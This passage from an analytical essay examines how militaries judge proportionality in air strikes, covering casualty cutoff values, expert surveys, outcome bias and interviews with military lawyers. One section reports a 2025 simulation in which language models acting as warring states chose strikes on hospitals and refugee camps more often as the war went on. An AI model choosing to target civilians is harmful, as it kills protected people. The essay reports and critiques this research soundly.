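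Walzer has also seen the argument used in the other direction. In wars against insurgents, the target is often one man in a village or a rocket crew in front of an apartment building, and even a few civilian deaths seem hard to justify for such a small target. The advantage looks larger if the staff describe the whole rocket campaign rather than the one crew.

Both predictions could be right about different strikes. Commanders may decide routine strikes below the cutoff by the number alone, since nobody has a reason to discuss the target. When the estimate is high and somebody wants to attack anyway, staff may describe the advantage in more ambitious terms. A researcher with access to the files could check whether staff claim a greater advantage for similar targets as the estimates rise.

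The philosopher David Mellow thinks people exaggerate how open-ended the comparison is. He argues for comparing military action with a baseline of what would have happened without the action, and for placing moral restrictions on that baseline.

### Hurka on what counts

Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) argues that an attack's benefits count toward proportionality only if they help achieve the war's just causes, such as resisting aggression, or reduce the losses involved in achieving them. Testing a new weapon does not count, nor does the pleasure soldiers take in testing it. Deterring future aggressors does count once there is a just cause for fighting.

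Hurka limits the kinds of benefit that count towards proportionality, but he finds no similar limit on the kinds of harm. In his view, economic damage counts against a war even though an economic boom would not count in its favour. According to *Proportionality and combat trauma* (2024), philosophers have overlooked the psychological harm that soldiers suffer by fighting and killing, which no casualty estimate includes.

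A casualty estimate may also depend on disputed moral rules about whom to count, not only on floor area and population density. Hurka suggests that civilians who deliberately shield a military site take on some responsibility for their own deaths, so those deaths count for less, but still count. American analysts leave these voluntary shields out of the estimate and count involuntary shields in full. Some of the writers Hurka discusses would blame the deaths of involuntary shields mainly on the enemy who hid among civilians. Hurka could not decide how much those deaths should count.

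Hurka argues that military advantage has no value of its own and can justify civilian deaths only through the further good it leads to. Destroying a command post matters if it helps to stop an invasion, and stopping a genocidal army justifies more destruction than recovering the Falklands. It follows that soldiers without a just cause can never satisfy proportionality, however carefully they fight. Hurka accepts that the law is probably right to apply the same rules to both sides, since both often believe their cause is just. His account is still awkward for lawyers, because under those rules a commander has to weigh lives against an advantage without considering what the war is for, which on Hurka's view is where the advantage gets its value.

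### Comparison without a common unit

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Hurka concludes that political self-determination and the protection of a national home are incommensurable with death and suffering. He looks for a more abstract value that underlies them all, finds none, and calls the considerations "irreducibly diverse". That leaves only intuition, which is clear in extreme cases but not in the ones between.

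Hurka thinks commanders can weigh harm against advantage, and that it would be a mistake to just rely on the cutoff instead. He rejects as a fallacy the argument that "what cannot be measured precisely cannot be measured at all". One can know, for example, that a tactic is disproportionate if it kills many enemy civilians to save a few soldiers.

Commanders can rank cases without saying how many lives a headquarters is worth. If four casualties are excessive for a particular command post, then five are too. If four are acceptable for a battalion's command post, they are also acceptable for a more important one in the same circumstances. A commander can use these comparisons to check a new decision against earlier ones, and a colleague can use them to point out an inconsistency. Reasonable commanders will still disagree about a range of cases, like the "zone of proportionality" in the Israeli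 court's judgment. The casualty estimate may have the most influence in that range, because the commander has run out of other reasons but still has a number.

Sometimes there are lives on both sides of the comparison. Amos Yadlin, Israel's chief of military intelligence, described a terrorist on his way to kill twenty people in a restaurant. Blowing up his car would kill three innocent people travelling with him. Hurka rejects any precise formula for such cases, "such as that 2.7 enemy lives equal one of ours", but proposes rough limits. A government may give its own civilians somewhat more weight than enemy civilians, while its soldiers' lives and enemy civilians' lives should count about equally. He therefore doubts that NATO should always have kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet over Kosovo, because some lower flights would probably have saved more civilian lives than the number of airmen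 lost.

In a later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), Hurka gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces, so even Yadlin's case requires more than subtracting three from twenty. The command post is much harder to assess in lives, because destroying it would save people only if a series of guesses about the enemy's next moves were right.

### What a cutoff value implies

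A cutoff that lets an officer accept up to ten civilian casualties to kill either a foot soldier or a senior commander does not account for the difference in military advantage. An Israeli order let officers risk killing up to twenty civilians in each strike, even when the target was a rank-and-file militant at home, according to a New York Times report quoted by Political Wire.

A cutoff that varies by rank takes some account of advantage, but it also sets how much one target is worth relative to another. Peter Gersten recalled a cutoff of thirty for Osama bin Laden, and The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) gives the same figure. Suppose the cutoff for a regional commander is three. An officer could then approve ten strikes on regional commanders or one on bin Laden for the same total of thirty expected casualties. The cutoffs would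 imply that bin Laden is worth ten regional commanders. That may be about right, but whoever chose the cutoffs may never have considered it.

The rate is worse if the intelligence is uncertain. If the leader is present only one time in five, it will take about five strikes to kill one leader. At the cutoff of thirty, those strikes would be expected to cause 150 casualties.

Reading the cutoff as an exchange rate between civilian casualties and military advantage can go too far, because the cutoff limits only what an officer may approve alone. A manager who may spend up to $10,000 without asking should still not pay $10,000 for a chair. Similarly, an officer with a cutoff of ten still has to decide whether killing a foot soldier justifies even one civilian casualty. The cutoff becomes an exchange rate only when officers treat everything below it as acceptable. Even a single cutoff for all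 targets has a reasonable purpose, since heavy civilian losses deserve a senior officer's attention however valuable the target is.

A cutoff also hides differences between plans that fall below it. With a cutoff of ten, plans with three and nine expected casualties both count as low. Walzer considers a junior officer who wants to replace an acceptable plan with one that is safer for the soldiers but more dangerous for civilians, though still proportionate. Walzer thinks the army should refuse, because the officer is moving risk from soldiers to civilians. If both plans fell below the cutoff, an army that looked only at the cutoff would have no reason to object.

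### The 3.14 exercise

Another way to set a number is to ask people how much harm they would accept. Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law division, tried this in 2002 at a meeting of experts on law and military ethics. According to Eyal Weizman's *665* (2016), Reisner described an armed militant whom the military was about to kill, and each expert wrote down how many civilian deaths would be legitimate; the answers averaged 3.14.

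Others in the Israeli military were looking for similar rules. After an operation in 2002 killed fifteen Palestinian civilians, Yadlin began working on ethical guidelines with the philosopher Asa Kasher. According to The New York Sun, they also asked a mathematician for a formula for the acceptable number of civilian casualties per dead terrorist.

An average doesn't show how much the experts agreed. If they all gave whole numbers, there were at least seven of them, because a smaller group could not average 3.14. Seven experts would get that average if six answered three and one answered four, but also if they answered 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 15. In the second case, five of the seven would accept no more than two deaths. A later study found that experts did not agree, and the philosopher Daniel Statman conceded that its results were lacking "as a practical guide", according to the Israel Democracy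 Institute.

The experts were also answering a question about one particular militant. Two of them could place the same value on civilian lives and still give different numbers because they disagreed about how dangerous he was. Applying 3.14 to another target would ignore that target's importance, just as a single cutoff does.

Reisner told Weizman, "As a lawyer I need numbers to work with," and said that any number could become a useful benchmark. This is a reason to have some threshold, but it doesn't support any particular one.

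As a general rule, the average of 3.14 other deaths per intended target would have been permissive. Weizman, in *Thanatotactics* (2006), counts 256 Palestinians killed from the air between September 2000 and July 2006, of whom 151 were the intended targets. The rule would have allowed about 474 other deaths, while the actual number was 105, or about 0.7 per target. If commanders had treated the average as a standard, they could have become much less careful without breaking it.

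### Adding up the strikes

Suppose that strikes with an estimate above ten expected casualties must go to a more senior officer, and that commanders approve one hundred strikes with an estimate of nine each. None of these strikes is referred, so no one has to weigh the total of 900 expected casualties, even though a single strike with an estimate of eleven would have been referred.

The law also does not require anyone to judge whether the harm from a month of bombing is proportionate. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a commander must assess the foreseeable harm from a given attack before it begins. On Hurka's account, political leaders deciding whether to fight must also judge whether the destruction from the whole war would be out of proportion to the good it would do.

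The argument that the total needs no separate judgment works only if each strike's advantage is separate. On this argument, if a commander has weighed each of one hundred strikes and found that its advantage justifies nine casualties, then together the advantages justify 900. But a staff may credit every strike on a rocket crew with helping to end the rocket fire, and so count the same benefit many times.

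Walzer suggests considering the value of stopping the attacks overall, not just of hitting one crew. That is reasonable if the staff also add up the harm from all the strikes. Suppose ending the rocket fire would justify 500 casualties. If the staff compare only each strike's nine casualties with that 500, the fifty-sixth strike seems as easy to justify as the first, even though it brings the total to 504.

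The advantage of each strike may also shrink while the harm grows. An enemy that has learned to replace its leaders quickly loses little when a strike kills the hundredth, but by then a civilian wounded nearby may have no clinic left to go to. And if officers approved the strikes only because the estimates were below the cutoff, they never made the separate judgments that the reply depends on.

Errors also accumulate. An estimate that is three casualties too low is hard to notice in one strike, but a hundred such estimates would miss 300 casualties. The total in the files also leaves out harm from strikes that had no casualty estimate, such as the one near the outdoor market, which got a low result. A hundred strikes like that one would seriously wound about 270 people.

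Weizman gives a political reason to track total casualties. People tolerate a method more readily if it seems less brutal, so armies may use it more often and for longer, until the "lesser evils" add up to more deaths than they were supposed to prevent. If a smaller bomb halved the casualties per strike but commanders ordered three times as many strikes, total casualties would rise by half. A government spokesman said in The New York Sun that by the end of August 2006 the Israeli air force had carried out three times as many targeted attacks as in the whole of 2005. The increase fits Weizman's argument but doesn't prove it, because Israel also began a major operation in Gaza that June.

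The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt (2022) summarises, holds military organisations responsible for harm of this kind. She calls it "systemic" when it results from rules of engagement, standard procedures and training, and argues that militaries wrongly treat it as accidental or natural. The officer who approves the forty-third strike may not know the total, but whoever set the cutoff could find out. Some philosophers object that an organisation cannot be a moral agent because it cannot feel guilt. An army could avoid this dispute by requiring a named commander to review the campaign each time the total of estimated casualties rises by another hundred.

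### Critics and defenders of counting

Weizman thinks calculation can become a justification in itself. The proportionality principle requires people to weigh harm but gives them no scale. In his view, military lawyers calculate anyway and then justify the attack by "the very fact calculation took place". He also objects that they take the available options for granted and make each calculation as though nothing had happened before it. For example, staff who carefully compare three bombs for the command post may never consider not attacking it.

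Devitt similarly warns that decision software can "nudge or coerce" people into complying with an algorithm's assessment, and that the public will then blame the operators instead of those who built and deployed the software.

Public arguments about war also use numbers in place of judgment. In 2014 Richard Kemp, a retired British colonel, told a committee of Israel's parliament that Israeli forces had killed about one civilian for every fighter in Gaza, compared with a world average of four. The Jerusalem Post reported his testimony as evidence of unusual care. *Who Knew Al-Qassam Was the Most Moral Army in the World?* (Opinio Juris, 2014) mocked this reasoning, since by the same measure the armed wing of Hamas would rank above Israel, because most of the Israelis it killed in that war were soldiers. A ratio of deaths does not show what attackers expected or what they hoped to gain.

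Defenders of counting can reply that judgment without a number is even easier to abuse, because a commander can always claim to have considered the civilians. If he has accepted an estimate of four, a lawyer can ask how old the population figures are, and a superior can ask why a similar strike last week had an estimate of twelve. Sarah Holewinski made a related point when she said that cutoffs force a conversation about casualties. The duty to count also appears in just-war writing, where *Proportionality in Warfare*, published in The New Atlantis, refers to the need to "calculate the prudent number" of people an operation will kill as a side effect.

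Counting also limits self-serving guesses. A commander who wants to attack has a motive to assume that the street will be empty, but the population table gives the same figure regardless of what the commander wants.

The figure may still be inaccurate. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes how Israeli analysts estimated the number of people in a building from the drop in phone use across the neighbourhood. If half the neighbourhood's residents seemed to have left, a building that normally held ten people was counted as holding five. The article recommends combining such estimates with surveillance and checking them after strikes. Judgments of advantage are much harder to check, because nobody can observe what the enemy would have done without the strike.

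That difficulty can make the imbalance worse. In a meeting about the Hamas lunch, a lawyer could have asked useful questions about the families next door but would have struggled to test a phrase like "the terrorist dream team". Weizman's criticism is therefore a strong argument for requiring better evidence of the advantage, though it gives little reason to abandon the casualty estimate.

### Attempts to score the advantage

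Itzhak Ben Israel, who ran weapons research for the Israeli military in 2002, tried to calculate how many members of an armed group the military had to kill or arrest before the group collapsed. He based his formula on the entropy, or disorder, of molecules in a gas. By Weizman's account, removing 20 to 25 percent of the members gives an 85 percent chance of collapse, and removing half makes collapse practically certain. Weizman gives the formula as:

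Q = 1 − (q ln q + 1/q ln 1/q)

Here q is the share of members removed and Q is the probability of collapse. The formula cannot be right as printed, because it gives a Q of about −4.2 when q is 0.25, and a probability cannot be negative. The standard formula for the entropy of two outcomes, −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), comes closer to the reported results, giving 81 percent when a quarter of the members are removed and 100 percent when half are. But if Ben Israel used that formula, it has the absurd consequence that the probability of collapse falls once more than half the members are removed and reaches zero when all of them are.

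Even if the reported results were reliable, they would not show how much civilian harm a strike could justifiably cause. In a group of 400, removing the first hundred militants would raise the probability of collapse to 85 percent, and removing the next hundred would add only 15 points. If three civilian casualties per militant were acceptable for the first hundred, only about half a casualty per militant would be acceptable for the second. The calculation also gives a driver the same weight as the chief bomb-maker. Someone would still have to decide how many civilian casualties the group's collapse was worth.

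A simpler approach is to score each target. Ilan Manor, writing on a Times of Israel blog, describes a system that gives targets one score for strategic importance and another for collateral damage. A blog is weak evidence of what the Israeli military does, but the idea can be tested with an example. Suppose a target scores 5 for importance and attacking it would cause twelve casualties. The harm scores 2.4 if every five casualties count as one point, which is less than the advantage, but 6 if every two casualties count as one point, which is more. Because the result depends on the scale, whoever designs the scores makes the moral judgment.

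Manor's own example shows how much a score depends on context. Rockets hidden under a Gaza hospital would normally make it an important target, but he considers these rockets less important because Hamas had many more elsewhere.

Counting is more useful for establishing the facts behind the advantage. According to Just Security, Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used serial numbers from captured and damaged German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put it at 1,400, and German records later showed that it was 245. An officer who relied on the intelligence reports when considering an attack on Walzer's factory would have thought that Germany was building almost six times as many tanks as it was. The correct figure would have removed a large error from his reasoning, though he would still have had to judge how many civilian deaths the attack could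 justify.

Staff could collect similar facts about the command post, such as how many units it directs, how long the enemy took to replace the last one, and how likely the officers are to be there. If they recorded these facts before seeing the casualty estimate, they could not adjust the target's importance to fit the harm. The commander would still have to decide whether the facts justified four casualties. Walzer offers no formula for that kind of decision. He refuses even to put a number on the risk that soldiers should accept to spare civilians, and would instead train officers by having them study good and bad decisions from real cases.

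## Experiments on how experts judge proportionality

Walzer's plan to train officers on good and bad decisions from real cases assumes that experienced people can agree on which decisions were good. Daniel Statman and four colleagues tested this in *Unreliable Protection* (European Journal of International Law, 2020) by asking officers, academics and ordinary Americans how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in two attacks. The answers differed enormously. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel give the detailed results in Hebrew in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (2019).

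### Two targets and a blank to fill in

The 289 academics came from 11 countries and specialised in the law or ethics of war. About 70 percent considered themselves qualified to serve on an official inquiry. The 234 officers came in roughly equal numbers from the United States and Israel and had served for 17 years on average. A comparison group consisted of 960 Americans who were neither academics nor officers.

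All participants read about a war between two fictional states. State B has invaded State A to annex territory, and the fighting has lasted two weeks. One possible target is B's general headquarters, and destroying it would have considerable strategic value. The other is a fairly small air base, one of three, and destroying it would make it harder for B to carry out air strikes in the area. Both are beside densely populated neighbourhoods. A less harmful method would not bring the same advantage, and the opportunity will probably be gone tomorrow, so participants could not avoid the proportionality question by choosing a smaller bomb or waiting.

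Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said yes then chose one of four answers: A may attack only if no civilians would die; A may attack at almost any cost in civilian lives; A may attack if deaths would not exceed a number the participant filled in; or the participant could not give a reasoned answer. The researchers told them to ignore injuries and damage to property, so the answers cover only deaths, whereas the American casualty estimate counts dead and injured together.

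At least 95 percent of the officers and about 90 percent of the academics accepted each target as legitimate, compared with just over 70 percent of the ordinary Americans. Officers and academics also tended to avoid the two extreme answers, while the ordinary Americans split fairly evenly between choosing an extreme and giving a number. Statman and colleagues took this as a sign that both expert groups understood the rule in the abstract.

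### How far apart the answers were

The table gives the answers of those who filled in a number. The "middle half" runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median | Air base: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Ordinary Americans | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

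The averages are not useful because a few people gave huge numbers. The officers' average was 11,448 deaths for the headquarters and 30,888 for the less important air base. A single answer of one million would account for most of the first average, and a single answer of three million for most of the second.

If staff expected an attack on the headquarters to kill 100 civilians, at least half of these officers would refuse it and at least a quarter would approve it. This disagreement makes the reasonable military commander a weak standard for a court to apply. A prosecutor would struggle to show that 200 deaths were excessive if a quarter of the officers in the sample would have accepted that many or more.

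Officers and academics accepted more deaths when the target was more important. The median officer gave 50 for both targets, but a statistical comparison of all the numerical answers showed that officers accepted significantly more deaths for the headquarters. The ordinary Americans showed no significant difference. The experts agreed that a more valuable target justifies more harm, but disagreed on how much more.

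Answers differed by nationality, but the officers' combat experience and the academics' field made no real difference. For the headquarters, the middle half of the American officers' answers spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israelis. The Americans also gave higher numbers, and people are usually less precise about large quantities than small ones. To allow for this, Statman and colleagues divided each group's spread by its median and treated a result of 1 or less as reasonable agreement. No group's result was that low. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with 1.15 for the headquarters, while the American officers were furthest away, with 5.43.

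The Israel Democracy Institute presented the Israeli officers' lower tolerance for civilian deaths as the most interesting finding. But the finding comes from answers to a questionnaire, which cannot show how either army behaves in a real war.

Only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers gave a usable figure for the headquarters. People willing to put a number on acceptable deaths may not be typical of their profession.

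In a response to Statman and colleagues, the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes the disagreement partly to the vagueness of the rule and partly to conflicting moral intuitions. He also thinks that participants made different assumptions about the military advantage, which the scenarios described only in general terms. One officer might think that losing the headquarters would cripple B's army for a month, while another might think that B would replace it by morning. An experiment that specified the advantage, such as shortening the war by ten days, could separate disagreement about facts from disagreement about values.

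Kremnitzer suggests that real military staffs express the military advantage in lives saved wherever they can. He also suggests they ask how many deaths among their own civilians they would consider justified if the enemy attacked for a similar advantage.

### What a standard procedure could add

Three officers might set limits of 30, 50 and 200 deaths for an attack on the headquarters. If each estimates the expected harm alone, they may disagree about the harm as well as the limit. Giving them all a standard estimate of 40 deaths makes their judgments more consistent by removing the disagreement about harm, but the officer with a limit of 30 will still refuse the attack and the other two will approve it.

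A casualty cutoff value could remove the remaining disagreement, but only if the officers treated it as the limit of acceptable harm. All three would refuse with a cutoff of 30 and approve with a cutoff of 100, so their agreement would not show which cutoff was right. Consistency still has some value, since what happens to people living near a target should not depend on who is on duty.

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that the team had hoped experts would help them find how many deaths a given military value could justify. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said. He and Statman still want to keep the proportionality rule, because experts can recognise extreme cases. They suggest that in doubtful cases a state should perhaps refrain from attacking unless it faces a threat to its existence, and courts should convict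 only rarely. But the follow-up article *In Bello Proportionality* expresses serious doubt that the experts can offer practical guidance.

Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the institute, thinks the experiment looked for the wrong thing. He argues that the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose and that the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring care. On this view, commanders must gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the likely effects, and investigate afterwards. Collateral damage estimation fits this account well. But an army could take all five steps and still kill 200 people to destroy an air base it hardly needed to attack.

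### The estimate as an anchor

The experiment also included a small test of whether a casualty estimate influences how many civilian deaths people consider acceptable. Some participants read that the army expected the attack to kill about thirty civilians. This estimate should not have changed their limit, because the number of deaths a target can justify depends on its value, not on how many people live nearby. Any shift towards thirty caused by the estimate would be an anchoring effect.

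Statman and colleagues report that the estimate influenced the academics and the ordinary Americans but not the officers, though their figures support this only weakly. They used a survival model, with the number of deaths in place of time, to measure how soon people said "stop". A ratio above 1 means that people who saw the estimate stopped at a lower number of deaths. The ratios were 1.61 for academics, 1.49 for ordinary Americans and 0.97 for officers, and none differs significantly from 1. The standard error for the officers implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.8, which includes the academics' 1.61, so the officers may be just as easy to anchor as the academics.

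Thirty was also a poor number for the test, since many officers would have answered close to it anyway. Two estimates, one very low and one very high, would have pulled answers in opposite directions and made an effect easier to see. The wording of the question changed too, because participants who saw the estimate had to say whether an attack that might kill thirty civilians was permissible before giving their own limit. Any difference could have come from that extra step instead of the number.

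Another group read that the attack had already happened and had killed thirty civilians. They tended to accept more deaths than people who read about a future attack, although the evidence for this is weak too. The experiment did not include a past attack that killed no one, so it could not show whether a bad result makes people judge a decision more harshly.

### Judging a decision by its result

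In *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, Broude and Levy (2019) gave short descriptions of military decisions to laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience. By law, investigators must consider only what the commander could have known, but knowledge of the result is hard to set aside. In *How do you judge tough military decisions?*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, Inbar Levy explains that people tend to call conduct wrong or unlawful if it turned out badly, a tendency known as outcome bias.

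Broude and Levy found outcome bias overall, though expertise reduced it somewhat. People with operational experience may be less prone to it than legal experts. If that holds up, it is a reason to include experienced officers in investigations, but they may also be more inclined to excuse a colleague.

Investigators are sometimes right to learn from a strike's result. Suppose one staff in five is careless, and that strikes kill at least twelve civilians half the time when the staff is careless and a tenth of the time when it is careful. An investigator who knows only that a strike killed at least twelve civilians should raise the probability of carelessness from 20 percent to about 56 percent. A fair test of outcome bias therefore has to tell participants everything the commander knew and did, so that the result adds no information about the decision.

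Seeing the original casualty estimate might help investigators resist the bias. An experiment could test this by showing half the participants an estimate of four casualties before telling them that twelve people had died. But the estimate could also make participants harsher if they took the gap between four and twelve as proof of a blunder.

Outcome bias may affect commanders before the strike too. A commander who expects investigators to judge him by the result has one more reason to rely on a numerical estimate he can defend afterwards.

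### Simulations without commanders

Two studies from 2025 use computer models in place of people, so they cannot show whether a collateral damage estimate informs or replaces a commander's judgment.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models simulate an air war. In each of 90 runs, a single model controlled all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

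| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per run | Average dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

In runs of up to 252 actions, even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian strikes only about 1.4 percent of the time. But such strikes became much more common as the war went on, so a staff officer who checked only a model's first few suggestions could judge it too favourably.

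Drinkall also measures the models' "tolerance for civilian harm". The average simulated casualty figure for strikes on dual-use and civilian targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. But the models never saw these figures. Drinkall gave each type of target a fixed number based on past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 30 for a railway station. The railway figure is the average of three attacks that killed 61, 18 and 12 people. The rise shows that the models chose different kinds of target, not that they accepted higher casualty estimates, so the benchmark's clearest result is about distinction rather than proportionality.

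Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. His study also had no human players for comparison. The models had to explain their choices in under thirty words, which left little room to weigh competing considerations.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate an officer and an AI assistant who jointly assess proportionality. The two have an hour to consider a cyberattack that would disable an air defence network in a coastal city but might also cut a hospital's data links. No officer took part. In the simulation the officer's expertise is a number that starts at 0.50, and trust, workload and shared awareness are numbers too. Equations change them over time. For example, the AI's authority changes at this rate:

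0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

The starting values are 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for shared awareness and 0.35 for uncertainty. These give a rate of 0.18, so the AI's authority rises at first. Later, trust collapses and its authority falls. The proportionality score is positive for only 44 percent of the hour, and Maathuis and Cools conclude that the team would have to delay, abandon or replan the attack.

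The score has little to do with the legal rule. In this simulation, military advantage depends partly on the AI's authority, so the advantage falls when the officer takes back control, even though the air defence network is as important as before. Maathuis and Cools cite as a strength that the model's behaviour matches what one would expect from doctrine, such as withdrawing authority under uncertainty, but they wrote that behaviour into the equations.

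### The missing experiment

Statman and colleagues gave some participants an estimate but did not give anyone a cutoff value. To test whether calculation replaces judgment, researchers would need to vary the estimate, the cutoff and the target's importance separately. The participants should be officers and legal advisers who have worked on real strikes.

Each participant would read a file on either a lone lookout or a brigade headquarters, with an estimate of nine or eleven casualties and a cutoff of ten or twenty. Every file would give the participant authority to approve the attack, even above the cutoff. Otherwise, an officer who refused an attack above the cutoff might only be following the rule on referral. Participants would then say whether the harm was excessive and, separately, whether they would attack.

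The table shows two patterns the researchers might find, with invented approval rates.

| File | Weighing, cutoff 10 | Weighing, cutoff 20 | Relying on the number, cutoff 10 | Relying on the number, cutoff 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookout, 9 casualties | 15% | 15% | 85% | 85% |
| Lookout, 11 casualties | 10% | 10% | 30% | 85% |
| Headquarters, 9 casualties | 85% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Headquarters, 11 casualties | 80% | 80% | 35% | 90% |

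Officers who weigh harm against advantage approve far more attacks on the headquarters than on the lookout, whatever the cutoff. Officers who rely on the number treat the two targets almost alike. With a cutoff of ten, their approval rate for the headquarters strike drops by 55 percentage points between nine and eleven casualties, but with a cutoff of twenty it does not drop at all. The casualties are the same under both cutoffs, so the two extra casualties cannot explain the difference.

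An officer might also reasonably treat the cutoff as information, thinking that whoever chose ten knew something about the campaign that the file leaves out. To test this, the researchers could tell half the participants that the cutoff was set only to limit the number of referrals. If approvals in that group still fell sharply above ten, those officers would be responding to a number they knew was unrelated to acceptable harm.

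Anchoring needs a separate test, in which the researchers would show one group an estimate of 5 deaths and another an estimate of 100 for a strike on the same headquarters, then ask both for the highest death toll they would accept. If the median answers were 40 and 78, the limit would have moved by 38, or 40 percent of the 95-death difference between the estimates. Other groups could see a range, or just the word "low", to test whether the form of the estimate matters.

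The main obstacle is finding enough officers. If each officer judged one file, the researchers would need about 200 officers in each of four groups, or nearly 800 for one type of target, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point effect of the cutoff. That is more than three times as many as Statman and colleagues recruited. Fewer officers would be enough if each judged several files, but they might notice what was changing between files and try to look consistent.

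Participants would still know that nobody was going to die. An army could make the test more realistic by running it inside a targeting exercise, with the usual software and time limits, and not telling officers which files belonged to the experiment. The software could then record whether officers opened the description of the target before approving the strike.

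## Interviews with legal advisers and commanders

Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, spent much of the 2010s asking American and Israeli officers how their forces decide on air strikes. His interviewees had worked on real strikes, unlike the officers in Statman's experiment, who answered a questionnaire about a fictional war. Some told him about commanders who hesitated when a lawyer objected, and others described approvals that took seconds.

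### Who spoke

Jones's doctoral dissertation, *The war lawyers*, drew on more than 50 interviews with military lawyers and operators. By 2021, when he summarised the resulting book in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, he had interviewed more than 60 people. Targeting files stay secret, so a lawyer who remembers stopping a strike cannot show an interviewer the casualty estimate. Jones also holds a strong view that law enables violence as often as it limits it. The reviewer in Society and Space's *The War Lawyers* admired his use of sensitive interviews but thought he had said too little about what is left of the law once military lawyers have interpreted it.

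*Legitimate targets?* (Dill, 2015) examines how US Air Force commanders and operators choose what to attack. It focuses on what counts as a legitimate target, so it is more informative about military advantage than about the casualty estimate.

Wilke (2017), in *Seeing and Unmaking Civilians in Afghanistan*, relied on the report of a German parliamentary inquiry into the 2009 Kunduz tanker strike and a transcript of what the pilots said to each other and to people on the ground before the bombs fell. The inquiry had questioned dozens of witnesses, who knew how the strike had ended and had reasons to defend themselves.

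### When the lawyer comes in

During the Vietnam War, commanders kept lawyers out of the rooms where staff made targeting decisions. By the 1991 Gulf War, lawyers were vetting planned targets in Iraq from offices in Tampa and bunkers in Riyadh. Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary" but does not define the phrase.

Commanders still have a lot of freedom over when to call a lawyer. In *Remarks for National Security Law Conference*, Deptula (2023) recalls that having one in his planning cell in 1991 helped his staff strike quickly. In the same war, according to Jones, a prominent air force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell over a "clash of personalities". Some of the commanders Jones heard about kept a lawyer beside them day and night, while others preferred to reach one by pager. Lawyers told him they had to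 get along with the staff, introduce themselves to each team and ask to attend meetings. At Al Udeid, the air base in Qatar from which the United States ran much of its air war, the military moved the lawyers' quarters closer to the operations floor so that they could get there within minutes, even if they had been asleep.

A lawyer can achieve more when consulted early. If staff are still choosing the bomb for the command post beside the bakery, the lawyer can ask about using a smaller one or waiting until the bakery closes. Once the file is complete, with a weapon, an estimate of four casualties and the word "low", the lawyer can still send it back, but by then several people want to go ahead with the strike.

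Sometimes the lawyer arrives late and there is no estimate. Daniel Reisner, the Israeli lawyer who ran the 3.14 exercise, told Jones about an urgent strike where nobody knew who was in the buildings next door. Reisner reasoned that they were probably empty because no washing was hanging outside.

### "Can we go ahead?"

American and Israeli lawyers repeatedly told Jones that commanders asked them yes-or-no questions such as "can we go ahead?" Legal advisers formally only advise, but one lawyer said his advice seemed to have an "almost divine power" and could make commanders hesitate or depart from their intuition. A senior air force lawyer felt more like a chaplain, because commanders came to him for moral absolution as well as legal advice.

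In *Inside the Kill Chain* (Levin and Jones 2024), Jones recounts asking ten American commanders who was responsible for a targeting operation. Eight said the lawyer, and two said the responsibility was shared. The lawyers said it was the commander's decision. With only ten commanders, the true share who hold the lawyer responsible could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, even if Jones had picked them at random.

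Still, the disagreement suggests how a strike could go ahead without anyone weighing harm against advantage. The analyst estimates four casualties and leaves others to decide whether that is excessive. The lawyer advises that nothing is clearly unlawful, expecting the commander to do the weighing. The commander takes this advice as approval and assumes the weighing has already been done.

Lawfare describes a film scene that shows a related problem. A commander is about to lose track of two suicide bombers, and a girl is standing outside their building. The commander calls her lawyer, who says that someone higher up must approve the strike because of the likely collateral damage. She learns who will decide, but not whether the girl's likely death would be excessive.

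### Does "low" work as an approval?

Jones thinks the result of the estimate works as an approval. He told Levin that a young soldier can silence his doubts because the collateral damage assessment "says it's okay, and the screen goes green". Jones was summarizing in conversation, and his remark does not establish how any particular program displays its results.

He has better evidence from Baghdad, where an American special operations task force approved many thousands of strikes against Islamic State. The commander's team included lawyers and the controllers who direct aircraft. Each person who had to approve a strike held a table tennis paddle, red on one side and green on the other, and the commander authorised the strike when all the paddles showed green. An official who had worked there said that "sometimes it took seconds".

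Someone who answers yes by holding up a green paddle cannot add that the population figures are old. A few seconds also seems too short a time to compare a target's value with the expected deaths, unless the case is obvious or someone has already made the comparison.

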